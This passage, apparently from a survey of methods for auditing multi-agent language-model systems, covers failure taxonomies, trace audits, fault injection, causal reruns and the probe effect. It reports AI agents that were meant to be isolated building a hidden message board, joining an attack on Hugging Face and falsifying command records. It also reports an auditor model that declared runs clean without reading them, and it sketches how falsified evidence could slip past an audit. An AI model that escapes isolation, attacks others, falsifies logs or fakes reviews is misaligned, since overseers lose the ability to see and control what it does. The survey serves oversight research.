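Gu and colleagues also started from transcripts, but turned their list into probes at particular steps. MAST labels can describe a whole run. For example, *Ask Your Advisor* records which of the 14 modes occurred in each failed run and which was the main one. Such labels are easy to apply to a new system because nobody has to map its workflow first. But the label "incorrect verification" may describe a run of a hundred steps without showing where the bad check occurred.

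The public release has grown to 1,642 annotated traces, according to *ToMAS* (2026). *ToMAS* used some of them to build a test of whether a model can work out what its partner knows. *MASIF* (2026) combined 1,048 MAST traces with 780 others and had Gemini 3.1 Pro search them for what it calls implicit failures. Two people who checked 45 of the traces found 21 more such failures.

An old log may also lack the data needed to answer a new question. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 MAST traces for a fault that can arise when several agents use shared data at the same time, and found no instances. The traces record conversations and tool calls, while the detector looks for conflicts over shared state, so the researchers treat the result as a limit on where the detector applies, not as evidence that the fault is rare.

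Other questions make sense only for a complete discussion. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, score debates on matters such as city planning, where no correct answer exists. Each agent states a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in every round, and σₜ is the spread of positions in round t. One of their measures, balance, detects a group that collapses into agreement:

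balance = (1 − largest one-round fall in σ ÷ total fall in σ) × (1 − V ÷ (T − 2)).

T is the number of rounds, and V counts how often the spread switches between shrinking and growing. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. If σ falls evenly over five rounds (1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3), the largest fall is a quarter of the total and the balance is 0.75. If σ drops from 1.5 to 0.3 in round 2 and stays there, the balance is 0. An auditor in round 2 couldn't calculate either score, because both depend on how the debate ends.

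Pitre and colleagues report that their process measures agreed with human judgements of debates more closely than consensus or a model's overall score did. Applying their version for multiple-choice questions to the clamp case shows both its use and a blind spot. All three specialists switch from A to B, so their engagement (switching, weighted by the quality of the stated reasons) could be high. Their responsiveness is zero, because it counts only switches towards an answer with more support among the other agents, and no agent had chosen B. It is unusual enough to be worth checking when three agents abandon a shared answer at the same time for one that none of them held.

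However, the measure of influence only counts cases where others adopt an agent's previous answer. The pathologist misled the group, but the others took up its claim and not its previous answer, A, so by this measure it had no influence.

### Recording during the run and judging at the end

HarnessAudit, by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), tests the harness, the software that gives agents their tools, permissions and messages. It scores each run only after the run ends. Before a run, the researchers write the rules for the task, such as which agent may open which file, and hide them from the agents. During the run, HarnessAudit logs every tool call, file access, message and change of state. Afterwards, it loads the hidden rules and compares them with the record, so the agents get no feedback from the audit that could alter their behaviour.

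The benchmark has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software. The average task has 4.6 participating agents or other components, 8.5 role-and-tool pairings that its rules class as useful, and 27.9 that they class as forbidden. The rules are fixed, like a probe's questions, but they apply to a kind of event wherever it occurs. A forbidden file access counts whether it happens in the planning step or in an improvised exchange the designer did not expect.

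The scoring formula reflects the same concern with the route to the answer:

score = safety × (0.7 × completion + 0.15 × valid actions + 0.15 × stability),

where each part runs from 0 to 1 and stability is the performance under planted disturbances. A run that does everything else perfectly but has a safety rate of 0.6 scores 0.6. Across ten set-ups, Liu and colleagues found that completing the task was a poor guide to staying within the rules. Violations accumulated as runs grew longer, and most involved access to resources or the passing of information between agents. The tasks use simulated services and agents can act only through the supplied tools, so the record is more complete than an ordinary deployment could expect.

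A complete record is still hard to read. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) organises it around the claims a reviewer wants to check. The software runs beside an unmodified agent session and copies its messages, tool calls and results. A tracing agent then groups these records into pieces of work and links them with labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". The reviewer starts at a conclusion and follows the links back to a file, plot or command output.

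If someone adapted LEDGER to the clamp case, the reviewer would start at "clamp injury" and follow the links from the synthesis to three reviews, and from there to one sentence in the pathologist's analysis. After the analysis step, no "checked by" link would connect that sentence to the photograph. A designer could have written a probe about that gap only by anticipating it, whereas a reviewer working backwards would find it by following the links.

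Kim and colleagues explain that ordinary code extracts the graph's records, but a language model groups and links them, so a "supports" link is an interpretation that the reviewer should open and check. They demonstrate the system on two sessions, an analysis of air-quality data and a coding task. These demonstrations show what such a review looks like, but not whether reviewers catch more errors with the graph than with the plain log.

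### Interaction outside the planned steps

Probes at fixed steps depend on a map of the workflow, which can be wrong. Some changes happen between the agents' turns. For example, when a conversation grows too long, the harness may replace the older part with a summary that omits an instruction from the user. A probe on the agents' outputs misses this change because no agent has sent a message. Shah and Kathrotia therefore place "audit points" wherever the harness moves information, including when it summarizes, writes to memory or delegates to another agent. At each point, the harness records what went in, what came out and which checks it ran.

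The list of failures can also be a poor match for the system being audited. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues built MAST from systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. When each agent keeps a private context, some MAST failure modes, such as a reset of the shared conversation, can't occur. New ones appear, such as failing to discover that another agent has a needed skill.

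Agents can interact through channels that their designers did not plan, as they did at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another during a cybersecurity test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, which they had improvised inside a system for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

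The intended workflow had no handoffs between these agents, so an audit of the planned handoffs would have had nowhere to place a probe. A probe on each agent's own actions could have detected the board, but only by checking for contact with others, which is an odd thing to check for in an agent in isolation. There was time to raise an alarm, since the main board started on the evening of 8 July and the attack began on 11 July, but someone would have had to be watching the shared infrastructure or the agents' actions in general.

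Reading transcripts afterwards worked better, partly because the investigators knew what to look for. Once OpenAI knew where the board was, it searched its transcripts for that location, which turned up most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined. The investigators also had a copy of the board, so they drew 100 messages from it at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but contained only a little over 90% of the activity itself. An auditor with only transcripts can't make such an estimate, because they have no separate record to compare the transcripts against.

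The records had other gaps. Some communication took place on other boards or outside the system. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record of a command differ from the command that ran. METR found only small and obvious cases, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. These discrepancies are a strong argument for keeping the audit record where agents can't write to it, which Shah and Kathrotia recommend, as do Liu and colleagues. But protected storage doesn't help with a conversation that never enters the record, and Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged side channels as an unsolved problem.

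There was also so much text that the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. These readers wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators sometimes caught late. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they had read. METR believes the investigation would have been impossible in the available time without them.

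### Auditing work that the agents organise themselves

Some systems leave the structure open on purpose and let agents divide the work as they go. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, audit such systems by following the work instead of the steps. Their method, iCORE, maintains three linked records:

- a cooperation graph of what the agents did and produced, and which later actions used it;
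- an obligation graph of the work still to do, who has it and its status, such as ready, blocked, submitted or accepted;
- an audit map that ties each change in the second graph to actions in the first and to the evidence for the change.

If the software team from the earlier example worked without a fixed sequence, the coder might discover halfway through that the new feature needs a change to the customer database. Nobody planned that work, so a fixed workflow would have no probe for it. In iCORE, it becomes a new obligation with the coder's message as its origin. If an agent later marks it as accepted, the audit map must link that status to an action and to valid evidence, such as a passed test. Without the evidence, the obligation is unsound. Soundness is the weighted share of obligations whose recorded claims all have such support, so one unsupported obligation among five of equal weight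 gives a soundness of 0.8.

A second check is whether each task's assignment is stable, meaning that no other available agent would raise its estimated value by more than a set margin, ε. If the coder has the database change, the estimated value might be 0.6, compared with 0.9 for the tester. With ε at 0.1, the gain of 0.3 exceeds the margin, so the auditor can propose reassigning the task to the tester.

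Designers still fix much in advance, including the kinds of action that count, the operations that can change an obligation and the rules for valid evidence. They no longer fix the order of events or the list of tasks. The audit runs whenever an agent proposes a change to the state of the work.

The full method raised process quality by 11.5 percentage points in controlled runs and 26.4 with real language models, compared with passively observing the same records. It raised final performance by 15.1 and 31.0 points, respectively. The gains in final performance are better evidence, because the process score is built from soundness and stability, the two properties the auditor works to improve. But the auditor also steps in and proposes repairs while the agents work, so the results show that acting on an audit can help without establishing that a read-only version would find more faults than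 fixed probes do.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues also assume that the agents cooperate fully and have no hidden aims, and their method uses only observable actions. A secret message board would be missing from the cooperation graph. Its use might still be detected, because an agent that submitted a result from the board would have no recorded source for it, and the claim would fail the soundness check. If the agent also recorded a plausible false source, the claim might pass, depending on how strictly the designers' rules test the evidence.

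## What planted errors and interventions show about causes

To find out whether an error caused a wrong answer, someone has to change the error and run the system again. A probe's flag or a finished transcript cannot establish that the invented clamp produced the wrong answer. Counting failures over thousands of runs, as Gu and colleagues did in their read-only audit, cannot establish causes either.

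### Why the order of events is not enough

In each run that Gu and colleagues audited, one model played every agent, so the agents shared its weaknesses. Suppose the model reads blurred photographs badly. A blurred photograph then makes the pathologist agent more likely to invent an instrument and the other agents more likely to misjudge the tissue. The invention and the wrong answer will tend to occur together even if no agent acts on the invention.

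These invented counts for 200 questions show the effect:

| Photograph | Instrument invented? | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | Yes | 70 | 56 (80%) |
| Blurred | No | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Clear | Yes | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Clear | No | 90 | 9 (10%) |

In this example, inventing an instrument does no harm. The system's error rate is 80% with blurred photographs and 10% with clear ones, whether or not it invents an instrument. The overall error rate is higher on questions with an invented instrument (57 of 80, or 71%) than on those without one (33 of 120, or 28%) because more of them have blurred photographs.

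An auditor who had recorded each photograph's sharpness could split the cases by sharpness and notice this. However, there is rarely any record of a weakness inside the model. Changing only the message avoids the problem, because the model and the photograph stay the same on both sides of the comparison.

### Correcting one message and repeating the rest

To measure the causal effect of a message, stop the run at that message and keep everything before it. Then repeat the rest many times with the message as the agent wrote it, and many times with a corrected version. The effect is

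P(right answer | message corrected) − P(right answer | message as written).

Here are invented results for two versions of the clamp case, with 50 reruns on each side:

| What is really going on | Right answers, message as written | Right answers, clamp removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clamp misleads the other agents | 10 of 50 | 35 of 50 | +50 points |
| The model misreads the tissue anyway | 10 of 50 | 12 of 50 | +4 points |

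The 95% margin of error is about 17 points in the first row and 16 in the second. The clamp clearly has an effect in the first version, but its effect could easily be zero in the second.

The reruns of the unchanged message are essential because the original failure was one random draw. Here the same message leads to a right answer one time in five, so someone who corrected it and reran the system once would have a 20% chance of getting a right answer even if the correction did nothing.

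The correction should also be small. Deleting only the sentence about the clamp tests the effect of that sentence. Replacing the analysis with "there is no clamp, and disease caused the band" would combine that effect with the effect of giving the other agents the answer.

In fault injection, researchers take a run that went well, plant an error and see how often the answer goes wrong. This shows which kinds of error the system can't withstand, but not whether such an error caused a particular past failure.

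### Planting faults with llmmas-otel

Seyedghorban and colleagues built a tool for this, llmmas-otel, which wraps an existing multi-agent system. The developer marks a few places in the system's code, such as the start of a phase, an agent's turn or a message between agents. The developer then runs a task once for a baseline, switches on a fault rule and runs the task again. Each rule can be targeted by phase, agent, sender or recipient.

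The tool records each run in OpenTelemetry format, an open standard for tracing software. For each message, the trace holds the sender, the recipient, the channel, a short preview and a hash, a fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The tool labels the operation affected by a planted fault but keeps it in its usual place in the trace, so a developer can compare runs with and without the fault step by step. The tool doesn't yet automate this comparison.

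| Where the fault goes | Available faults |
|---|---|
| Sending a message | Delay, loss, shortening |
| Receiving a message | Delay, loss |
| Tool call | Delay, missing tool, timeout, malformed result |
| Model call | Delay, rate limit, timeout, network error, malformed reply |

These faults imitate technical failures, so none of them would introduce an error like the invented clamp, which is a plausible false statement in a message that arrives on time and intact. Developers can add their own faults, and the obvious addition would be a rule that replaces one sentence in a message.

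The first validation tested only delays. The researchers ran 30 programming tasks five times per condition on two systems, their small planner-and-coder demonstration and ChatDev, in which agents design, write and test software. They added a one-second delay to a model call or to a message, then divided the extra running time by the length of the delay. A result of 1 means the one-second delay lengthened the run by one second.

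The demonstration system averaged 1.05 for the model call and 1.30 for the message. ChatDev averaged 48.1 and 59.2, with medians of 13.9 and 6.6. Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret the ChatDev figures as a small delay cascading through later steps, but that is doubtful because a pause doesn't change anything the agents read, and conversations like ChatDev's vary in length anyway. The low medians suggest that a few very long runs produced much of the average, and the validation doesn't report how much the baseline varied. It also measured only time, not whether the software worked. The tool can evidently plant and record faults, but the validation provides little evidence about how errors spread.

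### Provoking failures in simulated workplaces

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) set up simulated workplaces where a particular failure is likely, then let the agents work. In one, several customer-service agents can each compensate a customer within their own limits, but their combined payments must stay under a shared cap. The agents exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs.

Because the researchers control the workplace, they can change one condition and keep the others the same. In a simulated incident review, a colleague wrongly blames an outside vendor. The reviewer publicly blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs when the colleague was an intern, and in 20.0% when the colleague was a vice-president with power over the reviewer. With 120 runs per condition, this is good evidence that the colleague's position caused some of the errors. In a smaller experiment meant to separate the effects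 of title and power, power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points and the title alone didn't raise it. But with only 12 runs per condition, the difference could be chance (p = 0.07).

The researchers then tested whether an auditor could diagnose such failures from the record. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 100 new runs without the labels or the scoring data. The failure that the workplace was designed to provoke had occurred in 44 of them, and the auditor identified all 44. The paper calls these runs "seeded", although nobody had inserted an error into them.

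The auditor also had to cite evidence in a fixed format. In 80 of its 81 findings, every citation quoted an existing step word for word. With a short, plain prompt, the same model met that standard in only 42 of 87 findings. It still reported a problem in all 44 seeded runs, so the format made the findings easier to check but didn't make the auditor better at noticing failures. The plain version also lacked the software that validates citations before submission, which explains part of the gap.

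A citation that can be located proves only that the passage exists. The passage may not support the finding, and the step it comes from may not have caused the failure. In the blurred photographs example, an auditor could quote the invented instrument and the wrong answer perfectly and still be mistaken about how they are connected. A well-formed report also doesn't prove that the auditor read the record. With Grok 4.20 Reasoning as the auditor, 97 of 100 reports had a valid format, but it identified only 18 of the 44 failures. Its logs show that it requested parts of the record and then declared runs clean before the text had arrived.

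False alarms are harder to count. GPT-5.6 Sol reported failures in 33 of the other 56 runs (42 with the plain prompt). Those 33 reports would be a false-alarm rate of 59% if all 56 runs had been clean, but the runs were labeled negative only because the expected failure did not occur. In one of them, a personnel specialist returned a garbled fragment, and the assistant told an employee that the specialist had confirmed a colleague's change of team. The auditor was right to report a failure there, even though the run counted as negative because no restricted information had leaked.

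GPT-5 mini reviewed all 37 findings from these runs and rated each as supported. The researchers themselves discuss four, which they chose because the evidence was easy to follow. The real false-alarm rate is therefore between zero and 59%, and people would have to read all 56 runs to determine it.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues also gave the auditor 100 traces from the public MAST collection. It reported one finding in each of 29 traces, and every citation could be located. In one software-repair run, an agent explained that a test couldn't run until someone installed a library, and added the output it expected. The planner treated this prediction as a real test result and declared the repair verified. The test on MAST shows that the auditor can process other systems' logs. But the researchers did not compare its findings with an answer key, so nobody knows how many of the 29 were right or what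 it missed in the other 71 traces.

To test a diagnosis, the researchers repaired the workflow where the auditor had located the failure. For the compensation cap, they added a check of the customer's total at payment. They ran each of the five repaired workplaces 20 times, and the targeted failure occurred in 3 of the 100 runs. This is encouraging, but they did not run the unrepaired workplaces alongside the repaired ones, and all the new runs used GPT-5.6 Sol. The vendor error did not occur in any of the 20 runs with its repair, but this proves little because GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same family, had never blamed the vendor in 12 unrepaired runs with the powerful vice-president.

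### Searching a failed run for the step to blame

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for the decisive error in a failed run. DeepSeek-R1 writes a corrected version of the first step, and the system reruns everything after it. If the run fails again, DeepSeek-R1 restores the first step and corrects the second, and so on until a rerun succeeds. *AgenTracer* labels the step corrected in that rerun as the decisive error.

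For successful runs, the software instead corrupts a randomly chosen step and repeats the rest. If the run then fails, the corrupted step counts as the decisive error.

The two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems without human annotators. The researchers used these runs to train a small model, AgenTracer-8B, to find the decisive error by reading a log. On the Who&When logs, without being given the correct answer, it named the right step in 37.3% of runs by algorithm-assembled teams and 20.7% of runs by Magentic-One. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, scored 38.8% and 19.0%. Claude Opus 5 has since done better than both, but AgenTracer-8B's result was good for a small model. When three systems received its diagnoses before trying again, their performance rose by between 4.8% and 14.2%.

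The labels are less certain than they look because the procedure reruns each correction only once. Suppose each rerun has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck. If the search tests ten harmless steps before it reaches the real error, there is about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one of those reruns succeeds, causing the search to stop too early and blame the wrong step.

The analyser also sees the correct solution. It has instructions not to reveal the whole solution, but a strong correction at an early step could still prevent a later mistake. In the clamp case, adding "check whether any instrument is really visible" to the question might correct the final answer, even though the question contained no error.

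### Testing a suspicion and allowing it to fail

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, whose name is short for "do-then-verify", treat the blamed step as a hypothesis that a rerun can support or refute. A language model first divides the log of a failed run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan. For each attempt it names a suspect step and writes an edit, either to the coordinating agent's plan or to that agent's instructions to a colleague. The system returns to its saved state at that step, applies the edit and continues. It does this three times, and the results fall into four classes:

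- **Validated:** at least two of the three reruns succeed.
- **Partially validated:** fewer than two succeed, but at least two carry out the edit and get about one milestone further.
- **Refuted:** at least two carry out the edit and don't get that much further.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else, often because the agents did not carry out the edit.

The researchers tested DoVer on web-research tasks from AssistantBench and GAIA and on maths problems from GSMPlus, but they did not classify the hypotheses for GSMPlus.

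| Tasks | Attempts edited | Successful reruns | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

One refuted hypothesis was that a run failed because a browsing agent did not find a data file. The agent had already opened the file. DoVer's edit was an instruction to open it, and the agent did so again, but the run still failed. In an inconclusive case, the edit was an instruction to jump to the bottom of a page, but the browsing agent had no tool to do this. After the researchers added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer's edits solved three previously inconclusive cases.

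Reporting so many inconclusive results is a strength of the study, but its main results lack a comparison with unedited reruns from the same step. They compare the edited reruns only with the original failure and with two methods that revise the work at the end, which rescued none of 26 failed GAIA cases. If unedited reruns succeeded 20% of the time, a useless edit would still succeed in at least two of three reruns about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). On the harder tasks, about 15% of hypotheses were validated, so luck could account for a good share of those validations.

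The 49% on GSMPlus is especially hard to interpret because the system had failed only 214 of 2,400 problems, and a system that is usually right may well succeed on a second try without any help. A refuted diagnosis may also still be correct, because the edit used to test it may have been badly written.

### What a hint to a simulated doctor measures

Interventions can also go wrong by containing too much. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a doctor agent questions a patient agent for ten turns and may then consult a specialist agent for five more. GPT-4.1 plays all the agents, and no humans take part. The doctor names its best diagnosis after every turn, and the researchers look for turns where the diagnosis changes sharply, which they call fault points. At these points, another agent inserts a suggestion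 that stands in for a human colleague's advice.

According to the abstract, correct interventions improved accuracy by up to 40%, while incorrect or biased ones reduced it by up to 6%. The effects were smaller in the main comparison, which used 50 cases. The doctor was right in 50% of cases without a suggestion, 56% with a correct suggestion and 60% when the correct suggestion came with reasons. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy to 48%.

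The 40% figure appears to come from small subgroups with a baseline of 19%. In one subgroup of 21 cases, correct suggestions with reasons raised the number of right diagnoses from 4 to 12. Another subgroup, of 25 cases, reached 60%, but its 19% baseline was probably copied from the first, since no whole number of right answers out of 25 gives 19%. Wrong suggestions also appeared to improve on that baseline, which is another sign that the comparison is unsound.

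The harm can be larger than 6%. That figure matches the result for suggestions with an overconfident bias, which led to three fewer correct diagnoses out of 50. In a different set of 25 cases, wrong suggestions during the patient interview reduced accuracy from 60% to 32%.

The study shows that a message at the right moment can sway the doctor, but it doesn't show how much correcting an error helps, because the agent writing the suggestions had access to the diagnosis. For a patient with an epidermoid cyst, it suggested cysts of the skin. Such a hint at the answer would probably help at many points in the conversation.

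To show that fault points are special, the researchers would need to give the same hints at random turns. The closest test is in an appendix, where suggestions are always given just before the specialist consultation. Across 1,061 scenarios, accuracy was 25.4% without a suggestion, 30.2% with a correct suggestion and reasons, and 29.7% with a wrong suggestion and reasons. Wrong advice helped almost as much as correct advice, so the interruption itself may be making the doctor reconsider. A careful experiment would therefore include a neutral message at the same step, as a placebo.

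### When no single correction changes the answer

Altering one message at a time can miss a cause. In the clamp case, correcting any one review still leaves two votes for B, so each review has no effect on its own, even though the reviews together determine the answer.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, deal with this by grading responsibility instead of naming one culprit. They look for a set of messages, X, whose change would have prevented the bad outcome, with no unnecessary members. Sometimes this works only if a second set, W, stays frozen as it was. Each message in X then receives the grade

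ρ = 1 ÷ (size of X + size of W),

and an agent's responsibility is the highest grade that any of its messages receives. Correcting any two of the three reviews would restore answer A, so each reviewer gets ½. Correcting the pathologist's analysis would probably be enough by itself, which gives the pathologist a grade of 1. The grades are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1.

Audita also handles omissions, such as a supervisor who never sends a required order to stop. Before assigning grades, it excludes commands whose effects never reached the outcome, and it replays the run to test every cause it reports. Exact replay requires fixed model weights and deterministic software, so with commercially hosted models the method has to estimate effects from repeated replays, like the 50 reruns above. It also assumes that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel,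 which was not true of the OpenAI agents because they had improvised a message board.

Du and Chen report that Audita made about a third as many attribution errors as a language-model judge on teams solving maths problems. They also report that it recovered planted responsibility exactly on CulpaBench. Because they built CulpaBench themselves with known causes, the second result mainly checks the calculation and is weak evidence that Audita would assign responsibility correctly in real accidents.

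Their distinction between causing harm and being at fault is still useful. They describe an attacker who issues a harmful command only if an innocent agent has sent a certain message. Replaying the interaction without that message prevents the harm, which correctly shows that the innocent agent was a cause, but Audita finds an agent culpable only if it also broke a rule that applied to it. The clamp case has a milder version of the same problem. The surgeon's remark that instruments can crush tissue was true, but without it the answer would probably have stayed at A.

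### From a probe's flag to a rerun

Probes test whether a statement is true, and reruns without the statement test whether it affected the outcome, so each method can catch what the other misses. Removing the surgeon's remark would have a large effect, but a probe would find nothing wrong with it. An invented detail that no other agent uses would fail the probe, but removing it would have no effect. The pathologist's clamp is the error to fix because it is both false and influential.

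The auditor uses the read-only probe to choose which step to test, then restores the run at that step and repeats the rest with three versions of the message: the original, one without the clamp, and one with a harmless change of wording. If removing the clamp improves the result more than the harmless change does, the clamp affected it. In this small system, three reviews and a synthesis follow the analyses, so testing one flag with 50 reruns of each version would take 600 model calls.

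That is impractical for an audit with thousands of flags, but an auditor could estimate how much a type of failure matters on average by drawing 200 flagged messages of that type at random and rerunning each one twice as written and twice corrected. The average difference in outcomes would estimate the effect of the failure type, though four reruns are too few to judge any single message. The sample has to include runs that ended well. Some failed runs would succeed on a second try even without the correction, and a sample of only failed runs would miss the cases in which the system recovered from the error.

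Reruns also require a system that can return to an earlier state. Ma, Zhang and colleagues had to add saved checkpoints to the frameworks they tested, which took considerable work. If an agent has already sent an email or changed a live database, the rerun also needs a simulated copy of whatever the agent acted on, because restoring the agent's messages doesn't undo those actions.

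## When observing the system changes it

An observer can unintentionally disturb a system. Programmers call this the probe effect, and Jason Gait described it in 1986 in *A Probe Effect in Concurrent Programs*. A concurrent program has several parts that run at the same time, and its result can depend on which part reaches shared data first.

Suppose an account holds 100, and two parts of a bank's program each read the balance, add 10 and write the result back. If one part finishes before the other starts, the balance ends at 120. If both read before either writes, both write 110 and one deposit is lost. A programmer looking for the fault might add a line that prints the balance to a log, but printing takes time. The delay can hide the fault by holding one part back until the other has finished, or make it more likely by falling between a part's read and its write. Testers sometimes add random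 delays to expose faults that almost never appear in ordinary runs.

Many agent workflows are less sensitive to timing than this. A synthesiser that waits for three reviews reads the same three texts whether they took one minute or five. But agents respond to text, so an observer can disturb them in ways it could not disturb the bank's program.

### How an audit can reach the agents

An auditor changes the system most directly by adding text to an agent's context, even if the text contains no correction. If the auditor marked the pathologist's analysis "checked", the radiologist might take that as a reason not to look at the photograph.

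Questions can have a similar effect. An agent that must tell the auditor its diagnosis after every turn has its earlier answers in its context and may defend them more firmly than it otherwise would. Questioning a copy, as Huang and colleagues did, avoids this as long as the copy's answer never reaches the original.

Delays matter when the software has time limits, as it does in MedAgentAudit. The 2026 version of that study has a new title and a different first author (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*). The researchers gave each model call 600 seconds and allowed up to three retries. They reached all the models through the providers' own services, and some of the agents ran on the same model as the auditor. If the auditor's requests slowed the agents' requests, more calls could time out. Long replies are the most likely to time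 out, and each retry generates a new random reply, so the replacements would tend to be shorter. Nothing suggests that this happened, but keeping the auditor's text away from the agents would not prevent it.

Shared memory is an easily overlooked way for an audit to affect the agents it observes. Agents often read and write a common file, database or patient record. If the auditor saves its verdicts where the agents search for information, an agent can retrieve one several steps later, even though nobody put it in a prompt.

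An agent may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, which researchers study as evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues had models sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92. Current models are stronger and would probably score higher. The result shows that models can spot a test when asked to, but not that they change their behaviour unprompted. A read-only probe gives the agents no extra clue because they never receive its question, but a licensing-exam question can itself reveal that they are in a test. Comparing runs with and without probes can't detect this problem, because the agents could recognise the test in both. The problem affects how well the failure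 rates carry over to a real hospital.

### Two versions of one medical audit

The October 2025 version of MedAgentAudit called its auditors "non-participatory". They did not act as extra doctors, but the audit inserted contradictions into later prompts and made agents state why they had changed their views.

Requiring an agent to state a reason for changing its answer could affect what it does. It might keep its old answer rather than explain a change, or invent a reason for a change that had none. The requirement would probably also lower the measured rate of self-contradiction, even if the answers stayed just as unstable, because the 2026 definition doesn't count a reversal as a failure if the agent gives a specific reason from the discussion.

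The inserted contradictions raise a similar doubt about the study's conflict figures. In the 2025 version, agents left 66.1% of conflicts unaddressed in round 1, 37.4% in round 2 and 31.0% in round 3. In the read-only 2026 version, unresolved conflicts in MedAgents instead rose from 4.7% of checks at the first review to 76.4% and 82.2% at the analyses in rounds 2 and 3.

The inserted lists may well have made the agents deal with their disagreements, but the two versions differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show this. The agents ran on different models, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash came out after October 2025. The auditor must have changed too, because the 2026 auditor was Gemini-3-Flash.

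The measures also differ. The 2025 rate starts from conflicts that the auditor has already detected and counts how many the agents failed to address. The 2026 rate starts from all the texts that the auditor checked, including those with no conflict to resolve. Both trends can come from the same discussions, as these invented counts for 100 cases with three doctors show:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
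| Cases discussed | 100 | 10 |
| Texts checked | 300 | 30 |
| Texts that face a conflict | 30 | 27 |
| Conflicts left unaddressed | 20 | 10 |
| Unaddressed, as a share of conflicts | 67% | 37% |
| Unaddressed, as a share of texts checked | 7% | 33% |

The agents in this example get better at addressing conflicts, but the share of texts with an unaddressed conflict rises almost fivefold because the cases without a conflict end after round 1 and drop out of the count.

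The real audit has a similar selection effect. In MedAgents, three doctors analysing 2,395 cases would produce 7,185 analyses in round 1. The auditor checked 8,163 analyses for invented findings, which leaves 978 for later rounds, or 326 sets of three. So at most 326 cases (14%) went past round 1, all of them cases the agents had disagreed on. The rise in the 2026 figures is from a first review of every case to later analyses of the most disputed ones, so selection probably accounts for a good part of it.

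Selection makes the 2025 decline harder to dismiss, because the disputes that survive into round 3 are likely to be the stubborn ones. The researchers described the high rate at the start of each round as an artefact of the method, but they did not say the same of the decline from one round to the next. To find out whether the inserted lists caused the decline, someone would have to run the same systems on the same models with and without the lists and count conflicts the same way in both.

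### Pausing the run to question the agents

In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a debugger for pausing a run at set points and questioning the agents outside the dialogue. They tested it on an invented patient, a child who suddenly develops severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Doctors disagree about whether infections cause such cases, which are called PANS, or PANDAS when the suspected trigger is a streptococcal infection.

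The child visits one specialist at a time. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, plays each specialist and also a parent, who acts as moderator. At each visit, the parent and specialist talk without a script, and the specialist adds a summary to a shared medical record. Another agent holds laboratory results and releases one only if a specialist orders a test that would reveal it. After each visit, the software pauses the run and asks the specialist whether an infection triggered the illness. It keeps the question and answer out of the dialogue. A run of 15 visits takes about 180 to 200 model calls and cost 69 cents in the standard set-up.

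Questioning the agents has two advantages over reading their transcripts. Researchers get an answer at every pause, even in visits where the specialist never mentions infection, so they can follow a belief over time. They can also ask why an agent did not do something. The transcript shows that the psychiatrist agent ordered no streptococcus test, but not why. When the researchers asked, it replied, "Because we don't do strep tests. That is done by a pediatrician." The agent may have made up this explanation afterward, but it gives researchers a reason to check whether each specialist leaves the test to another.

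The software also saves every reply and reuses it when the same request is repeated, so researchers can replay a run, change one thing and see what follows. When they gave the agents a bulletin stating that the American Academy of Pediatrics recognised the syndrome as a research focus, the paediatrician moved from sceptical to neutral by the third visit and believed in an infectious cause by the fifteenth. Without the bulletin, it had only reached neutral by the fifteenth visit. The neurologist did not change its view in either case.

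In another experiment, the researchers tested six orders of the specialists, running each three times. The paediatrician's belief in an infectious cause depended on which specialists the child had already seen, and rheumatologists had the most influence when they came early.

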